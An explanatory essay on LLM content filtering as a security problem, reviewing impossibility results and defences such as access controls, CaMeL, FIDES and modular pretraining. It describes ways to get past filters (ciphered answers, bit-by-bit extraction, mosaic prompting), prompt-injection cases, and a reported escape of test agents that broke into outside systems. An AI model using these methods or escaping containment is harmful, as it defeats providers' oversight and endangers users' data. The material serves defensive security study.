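# David Glukhov's case for treating LLM censorship as a computer security problem

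## Why the authors think content filters cannot give guarantees

Large language models (LLMs) are programs trained on large amounts of text to answer requests in ordinary language. The companies that run them try to keep some material out of the answers, such as working malware or instructions for a crime. In *LLM Censorship*, a July 2023 preprint, David Glukhov, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues argued that no program that inspects a model's text can guarantee that such material stays out. They proposed treating this as a problem in computer security, a field used to managing risks that it cannot remove. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues revised the paper as *Position* (2024) for ICML, a large machine learning conference, restating the results but changing the thesis.

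Glukhov works on machine learning at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. Shumailov earned a doctorate in machine learning and computer security at Cambridge and was at Oxford when the preprint came out. Yarin Gal heads the Oxford machine learning group that Shumailov belonged to. Nicolas Papernot, of Toronto and Vector, studies the security of machine learning systems and supervised Shumailov's earlier postdoctoral research. Vardan Papyan, also of Toronto and Vector, is a mathematician who studies deep learning.

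In 2023 LLM providers relied mostly on refusal training and filters. Refusal training is further training, often on human ratings of answers, that teaches a model to decline certain requests. A filter is a program, usually another model, that checks inputs or outputs and blocks some of them. OpenAI had a moderation model trained to recognise 11 kinds of undesirable text, and Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails toolkit used an additional LLM to check inputs and outputs. Neither protection held up well against jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model produce content it was trained or configured to refuse. Daniel Kang and colleagues had already got past deployed filters in 2023 by exploiting how readily models follow program-like instructions. Glukhov and colleagues asked whether better filters would solve this, and concluded that such attacks are special cases of a limit that no improvement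 to filters can remove.

Their word for what providers do is censorship: any method by which a model provider restricts the text going into or out of a language model. The formal version starts from the set of all strings that a model's vocabulary can form. The provider picks out a subset *P* of permitted strings. Censorship is then a function *f*:

- *f*(*x*) = *x*, if *x* is in *P*
- *f*(*x*) = *x*′, otherwise, where *x*′ is some string in *P*, for instance "I am unable to answer"

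Whether a filter can give guarantees depends on how the provider defines *P*. Syntactic censorship judges text by its form, such as whether it contains a slur from a fixed list, while semantic censorship judges its meaning, such as whether it gives instructions for illegal acts. Rules about form can be enforced perfectly. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) point out in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that a simple automaton can check a text for banned phrases in one step per character. But readers can still understand a misspelled word that the list misses, so providers turned to semantic filters.

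For Glukhov and colleagues, a guarantee has to hold against people who are trying to break it. Security engineers therefore begin with a threat model, an explicit statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on machine learning systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. *NeuroFilter* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) applies a threat model to an assistant that holds private records. The attacker wants a fact such as a diagnosis and can send any series of messages and read the replies, but cannot see the model's internals, its hidden instructions or the records themselves. Glukhov and colleagues in places assume a considerably stronger attacker, so the practical importance of their results depends on whether real attackers have the abilities and knowledge assumed in the proofs.

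### Programs and Rice's theorem

LLMs write code, and a provider may want to block code that would act as a virus. A program is a virus because of what it does when it runs, so the filter has to work out the program's behaviour from its text. Two results from computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, limit how reliably it can do this. Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. In 1953, Henry Rice extended this to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property, so the property is called undecidable.

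A perfect detector of harmful programs could be used to determine whether any program *e* stops. For any *e*, one can write a new program that runs *e* without doing anything visible and then, if *e* finishes, does something known to be harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when *e* stops, so running the detector on it would show whether *e* stops. Turing showed that no procedure can determine this for every program, so no such detector can exist. Amer and colleagues prove the theorem in this form, for programs judged by the actions they perform.

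Glukhov and colleagues apply the theorem almost directly. Here, *P* is the set of descriptions of programs whose behaviour the provider permits. If the provider permits some behaviours and forbids others, *P* is undecidable, so no filter on inputs or outputs can sort every program correctly. The result covers only text that describes programs. In a summary box in the 2024 version, they extend it to text in general, but the proof does not support this and they do not claim it in the surrounding discussion.

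The authors also concede that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems. It concerns idealised machines with unlimited memory, whereas actual computers have finite memory and actual models read and write texts of limited length. This concession weakens their case more than it may seem to, because if outputs have a maximum length, only finitely many strings are forbidden, and Amer and colleagues observe that a perfect filter for a finite set always exists, if only as a gigantic list. For an undecidable rule, however, there is no general method for constructing that list from the length limit. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents, meaning language models coupled to tools that run code. With bounds on memory and running time, whether an agent will ever run a dangerous program becomes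 decidable but PSPACE-complete. This puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and nobody knows a fast method for those. That result describes the worst case, though, and reveals little about how hard it is to check the programs a filter ordinarily receives.

Glukhov and colleagues cite virus detection as evidence that the difficulty persists in practice. Fred Cohen proved in the 1980s that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it is a virus, and malware authors work hard to evade existing detectors. But antivirus software still catches a great deal of malware. An impossibility theorem about all programs is compatible with a filter that is right nearly all the time, and Amer and colleagues show that this type of result puts no lower limit on a filter's average error.

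A filter's average error is the wrong measure when someone is looking for its errors. Amer and colleagues consider an attacker who accounts for a fraction α of uses, gets a forbidden output past the filter with probability σ, and causes a loss of at least λ when this succeeds. The expected loss per use is then at least ασλ, whatever the filter's average performance. This holds even for rules that an algorithm could in principle enforce, so the attacker's persistence seems to be a stronger argument for a security approach than Rice's theorem is. Glukhov and colleagues come close to admitting this in the 2024 version, where they write that adversaries may not reliably find or exploit the undecidable cases, and that demanding verifiability may be "overly conservative". But they think attackers could reliably use encoded answers and forbidden material collected in parts.

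### Encoded answers

The second argument is designed to hold even for finite systems. It starts from the intuition that a forbidden text is still harmful in cipher if the reader can decode it. The authors turn this into a definition, the invariance of semantic censorship. If a filter must block *x*, it must also block *g*(*x*), where *g* is any reversible transformation of strings that the recipient knows how to reverse.

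They also assume that if a user explains a transformation *g*, the model can apply it and send *g*(*x*) in place of its answer *x*. They then prove that if the user might know an arbitrary code that the filter does not, the permitted set *P* is either empty or contains every string up to the length limit, so the provider must forbid either everything or nothing.

Suppose a model has only four possible outputs, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the provider forbids only *d*. The user may privately know a code that swaps *d* with *b*. A model that follows this code outputs *b* whenever its real answer is *d*, and the filter cannot distinguish a plain *b* from a coded *d*. Since the user may be able to turn *b* back into *d*, invariance requires the provider to forbid *b* too. Codes that swap *d* with *a* or *c* rule out those outputs in the same way. The set of permitted outputs, *P*, is then empty.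 The filter cannot return a refusal either, because a refusal is a string that must also be in *P*. The provider can avoid this only by permitting *d*.

The logic is sound, but the conclusion depends largely on how "forbidden" is defined. Amer and colleagues treat the forbidden set as a fixed list, and by that standard a filter that blocks *d* and passes the other three strings is perfect. They note that the two results do not conflict, because the policy in Glukhov's theorem depends on what the recipient can decode. Under that policy, the same string *b* can be harmless to one reader and forbidden to another.

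The proof also treats a user who may know the key as one who does, whereas the definition forbids a coded string when the user knows the key. This is extremely cautious, and a provider willing to accept a small risk could keep sending *b*. The theorem establishes that a filter that sees only the output can never be certain that the output is not a coded message. That rules out a guarantee, but a provider who only wants to make misuse rare and difficult can treat the chance of a coded message as another risk to estimate.

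The code is a further difficulty, because the user must be able to write down *d* to agree on a swap between *d* and *b*. This is easy when *d* is a single letter, but when *d* is a long set of instructions, a user who can specify the swap already has the instructions and gains nothing from the model. Describing *d* loosely, as whatever the true answer is, does not help, because the model could then send *b* and the user, not knowing what *b* stands for, would learn nothing. Glukhov and colleagues recognize part of this problem. They say that a realistic attacker would use a general cipher, which works without advance knowledge of the answer or of the permitted set. But a general cipher usually turns an answer into text that looks nothing like an ordinary reply, and a provider could decide to block such text. The proof needs the coded answer to be a string the provider wants to keep permitting,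 and general ciphers do not ensure that.

The assumption about the model has held up better. In 2023 the authors acknowledged that LLMs often made arithmetic mistakes and might fail to carry out a transformation correctly, but they expected tools such as code interpreters to make up for this. Agents like those Franco and Gershenson describe can routinely write and run code.

### Permitted parts, forbidden whole

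The third argument concerns what the authors call mosaic prompting, in which a user obtains a forbidden output by collecting permitted parts in separate conversations. It requires no cipher and works against syntactic as well as semantic censorship. The authors write the whole output as *w* = *S*(*e*₁, …, *eₙ*), where the *e*'s are the parts and *S* is the structure that says how they fit together. Any complex text can be broken down this way, ultimately into single letters, which a provider could not forbid and still have a usable product. The filter checks each part without access to the other parts or the structure, so it can classify every string correctly and still fail to prevent *w*.

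A footnote in the paper credits Isaac Asimov with much the same idea. Asimov's robots obey laws that forbid them to harm a human being. In one story, the laws fail because several robots each do something that looks innocent to them and together poison a man. In the simplest version, one robot puts a substance into a glass without knowing that anybody will drink from it, and another serves the glass without knowing what is in it. The two actions are *e*₁ and *e*₂, and *S* is the plan that connects them, known only to the person giving the orders. Inspecting either robot more closely would not help, since neither has broken a law.

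Input filters have the same problem, because if an answer is permissible, the question that leads to it normally is too. The 2024 version adds that a user can spread the parts of a plan over several accounts, or over models from different companies, in which case no single provider has enough material to reconstruct it. In *A Machine Learning Challenge or a Computer Security Problem?*, a summary for general readers, Shumailov (2023) concludes that harmfulness may depend more on what somebody intends to do with information than on its content. If that is right, the text often doesn't contain what a semantic filter needs to identify harm.

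The authors acknowledge that mosaic prompting requires the user to already know the structure *S* and which permissible requests will produce the parts. For example, someone who can assemble a forbidden text from single letters already has the text, so the model has contributed nothing. The danger is greatest when the plan is common knowledge but the parts take skill to make, and least when the plan itself is secret. Glukhov and colleagues add that a user might sometimes get the structure from the model too. They accept that the practical risk has to be judged case by case, which leaves open how often mosaic prompting gives an attacker anything useful.

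The most extreme form of the argument adds encoding, and it avoids the objection that a user must already know the answer to tailor a code to it. If a provider permits just two different replies, a user can instruct the model to use one for 0 and the other for 1. Each exchange then carries one bit, and enough exchanges can carry any text, including text the user has never seen. The authors conclude that strict output censorship can permit only a single reply. This worst case requires a model that converts the text without error, which they did not expect of GPT-4 in 2023, and nothing on the input side that blocks the instructions.

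### Filters that the results leave out

The encoding theorem concerns a filter that sees only the output. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that this strict impossibility result does not apply to what they call a "global" filter, which looks at several sources of information together, such as the user's request and the model's reply. In the toy case, a global filter would have access to the instruction to swap *b* with *d* and could therefore interpret a *b* in the reply correctly. The authors maintain that such a filter would still face undecidability when the instructions amount to a program, since it may be impossible to determine the outcome without running the model, and that it would remain open to mosaic prompting.

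The definition of censorship also omits methods that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Das and Fioretto built such a filter for assistants with access to private records. It uses a simple linear classifier, trained on activations from requests labelled as either legitimate or aimed at improper disclosure. Because the classifier acts on the request before any answer exists, encoding the answer does not by itself hide what the user wants. Das and Fioretto report that the method withstands attacks designed to defeat semantic censorship. The filter also tracks how activations drift over a conversation, to catch requests split into innocent-looking steps. Such requests are easier to catch than the ones Glukhov and colleagues describe, whose parts arrive in separate conversations or through separate accounts.

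Glukhov and colleagues set aside methods that judge a text by the model's internal states. They argue that whether a text is permissible depends on its content, and that internal states can at best serve as proxies for that, with the same errors and the same exposure to adversaries as other machine learning methods. The objection is fair as far as guarantees go, because an attacker can search for the errors that even a classifier with a low error rate makes. But it is an argument about how reliable such classifiers are likely to be, which only measurement can settle.

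## The proposed alternative: access controls and pre-approved messages

No virus detector is perfect, so system administrators also limit what a program can reach once it runs, which reduces the damage from a virus that gets through. Glukhov and colleagues mean this kind of containment when they call censorship a security problem. In the introduction to their 2023 paper, they name two standard methods, access controls and user monitoring. They develop only access controls in detail. These are rules that set which users or programs may read, change or use which resources.

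It is less clear that the impossibility results lead to this conclusion. They imply that a provider cannot guarantee anything about the meaning of a model's text, but not that security methods can provide that guarantee. Glukhov and his coauthors concede that mosaic prompting defeats syntactic censorship, the kind they recommend. A provider could in principle check every combination of approved messages, but they expect this to require unreasonable resources.

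The argument is stronger as a proposal to change the provider's goal. The provider would certify what a text can cause to happen, such as which files it can alter and which tools it can trigger, instead of trying to certify what the text means. This guarantee differs from the one that filters failed to give, and it matters mainly where a model can access files and tools that it could misuse.

### Four rules for levels of trust

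The framework appears in an appendix to both versions of the paper. It sorts the parts of a system into subjects, which give instructions; tools, which carry them out; and objects, which are files. Users are subjects, and a code interpreter or an email service is a tool. A language model is both a subject and a tool. Glukhov and his co-authors connect this double role with prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads, such as an email or a web page. The model may obey text it should only process. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell found in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) that models judge where a text comes from by how it sounds, regardless of its label.

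Every subject, tool and object has a security level, a rank of trust on a single scale. Four rules apply:

- **No unauthorised usage:** a tool may execute instructions only from subjects at its own level or higher.
- **Simple security property:** a subject may read objects only at its own level or higher, and may instruct tools only at its own level. Tools may also read objects only at their own level or higher.
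- **Star property:** a subject or tool may change objects only at its own level or lower.
- **Creation property:** a subject may create objects and tools only at its own level or lower.

The first rule would let a high-level subject use a low-level tool, but the second forbids it. The paper does not explain why. A likely reason is that using a tool usually means reading its output, and a low-level tool can only write low-level output. Many models start at the lowest level and take on the level of the first subject that prompts them.

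The rules derive from K. J. Biba's 1977 model of integrity, which means protecting information against unauthorised change. In Biba's model, subjects cannot read anything less trusted than themselves or write to anything more trusted, so untrusted information cannot corrupt anything of higher trust. Glukhov and colleagues point out that their rules reduce to Biba's if one treats tools as subjects and prompting as reading, and they therefore claim his guarantees. The claim is plausible even for models that confuse data with instructions, because a model never reads anything less trusted than itself. However, the guarantee depends on someone assigning the trust levels correctly.

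### An email assistant under the rules

Glukhov and colleagues list sample messages for an email assistant but don't apply the four rules to them. Suppose an employee, her assistant, her calendar and the tool that sends her email all have a high level. An email from a stranger gets a low level, since anyone could have written it, so the simple security property forbids the assistant to read it. A second, low-level model may read the email, but it may not call the sending tool or write in the calendar. If the email hides an instruction to forward the employee's inbox, the only model that reads it cannot forward anything. The drawback is that the assistant cannot tell her what the email says. Taken literally, the simple security property even forbids the employee to read the email herself, because users are subjects too.

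Glukhov and his co-authors accept that such rules are too restrictive on their own, and they use censorship to make exceptions. They rely mainly on prompt templates, which are pre-approved messages with blanks. The low-level model reads the stranger's email and picks a template from a fixed list, such as "[Sender] requests a meeting on [Date]". Ordinary software can then check and fill in the blanks, and the finished sentence may go to the high-level assistant. People can inspect a short list of templates in advance, and checking whether a message is on it requires no judgement about meaning. To draw up the list, the researchers suggest grouping similar records of past requests.

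A stranger can still trick the low-level model into choosing the wrong template, perhaps by making an advertisement look like an invoice, but using templates limits what the trick can achieve.

Templates also remove most of a language model's usefulness. In one sample, the sender "shares project progress, including accomplishments, challenges, and next steps", but the template has no blanks for any of these, so the employee would learn that an update exists but not what is in it. An email that nobody foresaw has no template. Glukhov and his coauthors note that if a provider restricts requests as well as replies and makes the model's answers deterministic, a table of stored answers could replace the model.

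More blanks would make the messages more informative but give an attacker more places to insert text. The 2023 version states that a provider can validate the templates exhaustively "regardless of the content associated with variable tokens", meaning whatever the blanks contain. This cannot be right if a blank accepts free text. The paper's meeting template, for example, has a blank for the topic, where a stranger could put an instruction for the assistant. In 2024 Glukhov and colleagues kept the phrase but added that regular software must handle the blanks and fill them only with values from a permitted set. Such a set is easy to define for dates but hard to define for meeting topics, because a meeting can be about anything.

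A flaw in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, shows the same weakness in a deployed product. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, Nvidia and several universities, the agent asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but it ran ping, which tests a network connection, without asking. Ping itself is harmless, but nobody had restricted what could go in the blank for the address, so hidden instructions in a code file could make the agent leak secret keys as part of that address.

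Glukhov and his coauthors also expect templates to stop encoded answers, because an encrypted text would almost never match an approved message. This is true for a general cipher, but their own two-reply attack would still work, because it extracts a text one bit at a time. To block that attack, a provider also has to restrict requests.

### Keeping knowledge from a user

In the email example, the user needs protection from an attacker who is a stranger. Content filters usually have the opposite task of stopping the user from getting something out of the model. The four rules do little to prevent this, because they let a low-level subject read any object above it and so keep nothing secret. Dangerous knowledge is also in the model itself, rather than in a file with its own level. An untrusted user who prompts a fresh copy gets a model at the user's own level with the same knowledge as any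 other copy.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who should not have it. In the classic model, published by D. E. Bell and L. J. LaPadula in 1973, subjects may read only at their own level or lower and write only at their own level or higher, so that secrets cannot leak downwards. Glukhov and colleagues explain how to adapt their rules for confidentiality in one sentence, which is the same in the 2023 and 2024 versions. It would let subjects prompt objects or tools only "at the same security level or higher". This reverses Bell and LaPadula's reading rule and would open the most secret files to the least trusted users. It also repeats the integrity rule for reading objects, so it leaves that rule unchanged. The sentence is probably a slip, but neither version contains a working rule for the problem with which the paper begins.

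Neither version tests the framework on a real system. The 2024 version adds a demonstration that GPT-4-turbo could give a harmful answer in a simple cipher, which supports the case against filters but provides no evidence about the alternative.

### What changed between 2023 and 2024

The 2023 title asked whether censorship was a machine learning challenge or a computer security problem, and the authors answered that it was a security problem. The 2024 title drops the contrast and says only that the limitations of censorship "necessitate new approaches". In the conclusion, the authors still criticise researchers for treating censorship as a machine learning problem, but they now ask for new kinds of censorship that can enforce a safety or security policy. The introduction no longer mentions user monitoring, only methods for controlling the flow of information, such as access controls.

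Glukhov and colleagues expand on the security approach in their revised discussion. Besides threat models, they recommend identifying safety-critical settings, where a deployed model must be able to guarantee that a policy holds. One high-risk case they mention is information that could threaten national security. Limiting guarantees to these settings is more practical than demanding them everywhere, since a provider could accept severe restrictions in a few settings and rely on ordinary filters in the rest.

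Glukhov and his colleagues also invoke Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule of cryptography that a defence should hold even if the attacker knows how it works. A strict template list meets this standard well, because publishing it would not let anyone send an unlisted message. A trained filter does worse, since an attacker with a copy could look for its mistakes in private.

Another suggestion from Glukhov and his co-authors is to study bounded adversaries, meaning attackers with stated limits on what they can do. This responds to the objection that the proofs assume unusually capable attackers, but they leave it to future work and specify no limits. They also suggest restricting how far models follow instructions that resemble programs.

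The most important addition is Glukhov and his coauthors' admission that it is unclear whether AI safety researchers want guarantees at all, and that the field may settle for empirical demonstrations of safety. In that case, they say, their work would still help people design attacks and make policy. But the argument for replacing filters depends on someone needing a guarantee.

### Later systems for AI agents

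The framework fits agents best, because they read text from strangers and have tools that can be misused. Engineers have since built similar systems for agents, but the idea is older than the preprint by Glukhov and colleagues. The programmer Simon Willison proposed the dual-LLM pattern three months earlier, in April 2023. In his design, one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text, which goes to a second model that has no tools. Glukhov and colleagues cite Willison and say that templates would fit easily into this design.

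In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti, Shumailov and others published CaMeL, a working system that builds on this pattern. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The planning model turns the user's request into a Python program without seeing any untrusted data. As the program runs, CaMeL tracks where each value came from and checks it against a policy before each tool call. A policy might forbid sending private data to anyone not allowed to read it. Untrusted text can influence which of the program's existing branches runs, but it cannot add a new step. Because the model writes a new program for each request, nobody has to approve a list of messages beforehand.

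Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include Shumailov, found that these guarantees can fail when agents give each other instructions. They set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked the first to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details. The first agent got the details from a database agent, summarised them and passed the summary to a notification agent. An instruction planted in the database survived in the summary. Although every agent kept to its own rules, the notification agent treated the whole message as a request from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

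Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark they built for such systems, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. Nearly all the improvement came from protecting the agents individually, but the attack on the three agents shows why the remaining 0.2% matters. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, though the drop was modest for the strongest models.

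Other researchers have found limits in CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) criticises its policies as local in time and adds temporal logic, a formal language for stating the order in which events must happen. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that CaMeL's information tracking does not label what someone can infer from a branch that the program skips. One leaked bit is tolerable, and most such systems allow it, but the two-reply attack shows that bits add up if an attacker can repeat the leak.

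Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft built a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). They do not cite the censorship paper, and they too start from Willison's pattern. FIDES labels data for integrity and confidentiality. A confidentiality label can list the people who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dan may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a text that draws on both. The agent may send information only if every recipient is on that information's list, and may take a consequential action only if trusted material led to it. For documents, these reader lists supply the kind of confidentiality rule that Glukhov and colleagues left out.

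Costa and colleagues handle the meeting request much like a template. A model without tools reads the emails and may answer only yes or no to whether any of them asks for a meeting. If the answer is yes, that model extracts the details and stores them where the planning model cannot see them, and the calendar tool gets them from there. Strictly, the yes or no is untrusted data that influences the plan, but they allow it because one bit leaves almost no room for a hidden instruction.

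The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with malicious instructions planted in the data. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent when no rules were enforced, and none succeeded against either that agent or FIDES when they were. However, the researchers had labelled as untrusted exactly the data fields that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used. The result is good evidence that the rules work when the labels are right, but little evidence of how hard it is to label data correctly in practice.

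The rules also had a considerable cost. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each GPT-4o agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no rules enforced | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, rules enforced | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, rules enforced | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The rules make some of these failures unavoidable. Many of the banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, and an agent allowed to do that is open to prompt injection. Other failures happened because GPT-4o handled the hidden data poorly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's average lead over a basic agent under the same rules grew from 8 to 16 percentage points. Both models are now old, so current ones would probably fail fewer tasks.

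Better models will not remove every difficulty. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as untrusted and having a separate, predictable program check every action, but it also describes two obstacles. The first is that a language model mixes everything it reads, so its output has to carry the security labels of all its inputs, and before long every piece of data carries every label. The second is that a policy such as "Do not share sensitive data" depends on what counts as sensitive, which formal policy languages cannot express. If a provider uses another model to make that judgement, the weaknesses of semantic filters return.

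Containment can fail as well. In one incident the paper discusses, OpenAI was testing agents internally with some of their safeguards off. The agents used a shared software package service to communicate between isolated test runs and get around network restrictions. They then broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The paper attributes the escape to incomplete enforcement, since the package service could make unchecked outside requests on the agents' behalf. This explains the incident, but almost any escape can be described that way afterwards, and it leaves open whether engineers can find all such gaps before a capable agent does.

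These systems also rely on the user being honest. Costa and colleagues state this as an assumption, and CaMeL takes its plan from the user's request. If the user asks for something harmful, neither system is designed to block the request unless it involves a data flow or tool use that the system's policy forbids.

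## Deciding what each user may get from a model

A vaccine researcher and someone planning an attack may type exactly the same question, and a provider that looks only at the text has to treat them alike. If harm depends on who is asking and why, as Shumailov suggested in 2023, the provider needs facts about the user that aren't in the text.

Glukhov and colleagues say little about how to decide what each user may get from a model. The 2023 version of their paper mentions user monitoring but does not explain what a provider should watch for. In the discussion, they assume that some users are trustworthy and others are not, so that access rules can confine whatever the untrusted users send. They do not explain how the designers who set each user's security level would find out whom to trust. This is easy for an office email assistant, because the employer knows its staff, but it is most of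 the difficulty in deciding what each user may get from a public chatbot.

Toby Shevlane's *Structured access* (2022), which Glukhov and colleagues did not cite in 2023, had already proposed controlling how people use AI systems. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a system at arm's length instead of releasing it openly. The developer must restrict what users can do with the system and stop them from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering it. Glukhov and his coauthors assume such a provider, since their rules work only if nobody can reach the model by another route.

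### Credentials for sensitive topics

In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) builds on the censorship paper and describes how a provider could take the user into account. Dual-use knowledge has both legitimate and harmful uses. Wybitul's example is a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Vaccine developers need the answer, but it could also help someone make a virus more dangerous. Refusing such questions turns scientists away, while answering them leaves the provider open to decomposition attacks, the later name for mosaic prompting. Models already respond to context, such as a user's claim to be a doctor, but users can make up any context they give in a chat.

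In Wybitul's framework, the provider and experts in each field sort sensitive knowledge into content categories and attach a verification step to each. In the sample scheme for pathogen biology, anyone may get basic knowledge, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require an identity check, and details of viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. A classifier assigns the model's answer to a category. If the user lacks the required credential, the system refuses and names the verification needed. If the classifier's confidence is low, the system may write the answer but log it and hold it for review. The system refuses by default when a request is neither clearly harmless nor clearly harmful.

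Drawing up the categories would take work, because existing safety lists mostly name whole organisms or compounds. Experts would have to break these down into separate pieces of knowledge and judge how often each is used for harm. Wybitul thinks chemistry shows that this is sometimes feasible, since the Chemical Weapons Convention lists both controlled compounds and their ingredients.

Wybitul claims that attackers would then need "legitimate credentials rather than clever prompting". This is true only if the classifier works. Someone who gets the model to disguise its answer, perhaps with one of the ciphers that Glukhov and colleagues describe, may never trigger the credential check. The most practical classifier Wybitul considers is an output filter, which he acknowledges is sometimes less capable than the model it monitors, a gap that attackers can exploit. Clever prompting could therefore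 still work without credentials. The framework still helps, because a provider can use a much stricter filter when legitimate users have a way past it.

Wybitul's case is strongest for requests that providers already refuse. If verification applies only to these, legitimate users lose nothing and some gain access. Safety need not suffer as long as the checks deter nearly all attackers. Stopping decomposition attacks restricts users more, because the provider has to put answers that are now freely available behind a check.

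To estimate what share of conversations verification would affect, Wybitul imagines a crude system that demands it for every question about pathogens. The estimate uses a million anonymised conversations, already grouped by topic, from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, the chat service of the AI company Anthropic. Wybitul kept topics whose labels contained fragments such as "virus", "immune" or "genom", then dropped those with fragments such as "agric" or "nutri". The remaining topics made up 0.85% of conversations, while all biology topics made up 2.98%. Wybitul treats 0.85% as an upper bound, since a real system would restrict far less, and compares it with the roughly 0.5% of queries that an existing filter wrongly refuses.

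The figure is rough. One of the fragments was "neuro", which must match many conversations that have nothing to do with pathogens, while pathogen questions filed under other topics are not counted. The data also leave out business customers, who may include many professional biologists. And because the figure is an average over all users, it doesn't show that some, such as virologists, would run into the check constantly.

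Wybitul also estimates that identity checks cost under $2 per user, paid once. Stripe Identity, the commercial service cited for this, starts at $2, so the true cost is probably $2 or slightly more. That is still cheap, but it covers only the moderate-risk categories, where the check is mainly meant to deter misuse and leave a record for investigators. Wybitul gives no estimate for verifying biosafety certificates.

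### Vetting and monitoring

A certificate shows a user's training, but not what they will do with a model's answer. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an account of Google DeepMind's safety plans, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) therefore combine vetting users at the start with monitoring them afterwards. They borrow much of this from banking, where the law requires firms to know who their customers are.

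An applicant would submit a statement of intended use for review, as many universities require for dual-use research. The provider would check government identity documents, lists of known terrorists and the applicant's past queries. Later it would monitor whether the user's requests match the statement. Banks look for sudden jumps in activity, changes in who owns an account and connections from sanctioned countries, and Shah and colleagues suggest AI companies could do the same. They would also restrict fine-tuning, which is further training on a user's own data, because it can add dual-use abilities without anyone noticing.

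Shah and colleagues' account of banking includes a close parallel to mosaic prompting. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so some customers split large sums over several days or accounts. Lawmakers then made the splitting itself a crime. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI providers should likewise penalise attempts to evade monitoring. But a provider has no obvious way to add up harmless-looking answers as a bank adds up payments. It can at least review a user's earlier conversations, which Shah and colleagues list as a possible input to a monitor. This would help against someone who collects the parts through one account, but not against someone who uses several companies.

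Shah and colleagues describe two ways to enforce the result of vetting. A provider can let everyone use the capable model and check permission whenever someone tries to use a dual-use ability, but this requires a filter to detect the attempt. Or it can give most people a model that lacks the ability and give vetted users the full version through a separate, secured connection. The second approach avoids relying on a filter, but training a separate model for every combination of permissions is extremely expensive.

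### Separating knowledge inside one model

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, try to get the effect of several models from one training run. Most of the researchers work at the company AE Studio, and two are at Anthropic. Their method, GRAM, places small extra modules beside the main processing block, or core, in each layer of a language model, with one module for each sensitive domain. If *E*₁ is the core and *E*₂ to *Eₙ* are the modules, the layer turns its input *h* into

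*m*₁*E*₁(*h*) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*) + … + *mₙEₙ*(*h*)

where each *m* is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

Gradient routing uses labels on the training data to determine which parts of the model learn from it. When the model trains on virology papers, the core and the virology module process the text together. Each training step adjusts the virology module, but it adjusts the core only with a set probability, one half in the main experiment. The other modules are off and learn nothing. General text always adjusts the core, and one time in five a random module is on as well, so that the model learns to handle general text with or without it. After training, the provider can switch off the virology module for users without clearance. Four modules allow 16 combinations of permissions.

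Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. The models had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised or proprietary code. They compared GRAM with data filtering, which means training a separate model for each set of permissions without the forbidden texts. GRAM kept permitted knowledge and removed the rest about as well as filtering did. Filtering needed five times as much computation as GRAM did to cover five sets of permissions.

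GRAM did better than filtering when half the training data had no labels. The researchers scored each model by how much of an ordinary model's training it would take to predict text in a domain equally well. An ordinary model scores 1, and a lower score is better on domains the model shouldn't know. GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed domains and filtering scored 0.85, because filtering treated unlabelled virology papers as general text and let the model learn from them. Roland and colleagues think GRAM's modules, once specialised, absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text.

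Even 0.60 is well above zero. This does not mean that the model kept 60% of its virology knowledge, because part of predicting a virology paper is just predicting English. But the researchers measured only how well the models predicted text, not how much practical help a model with a module switched off could still give.

They also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and tested a configuration that kept virology and removed the other three domains. The larger the model, the further it fell behind an ordinary model on the removed domains, and GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. The trend is encouraging, but the researchers ran the two largest sizes only once each, and the virology result at 5 billion parameters did not fit the pattern of the others.

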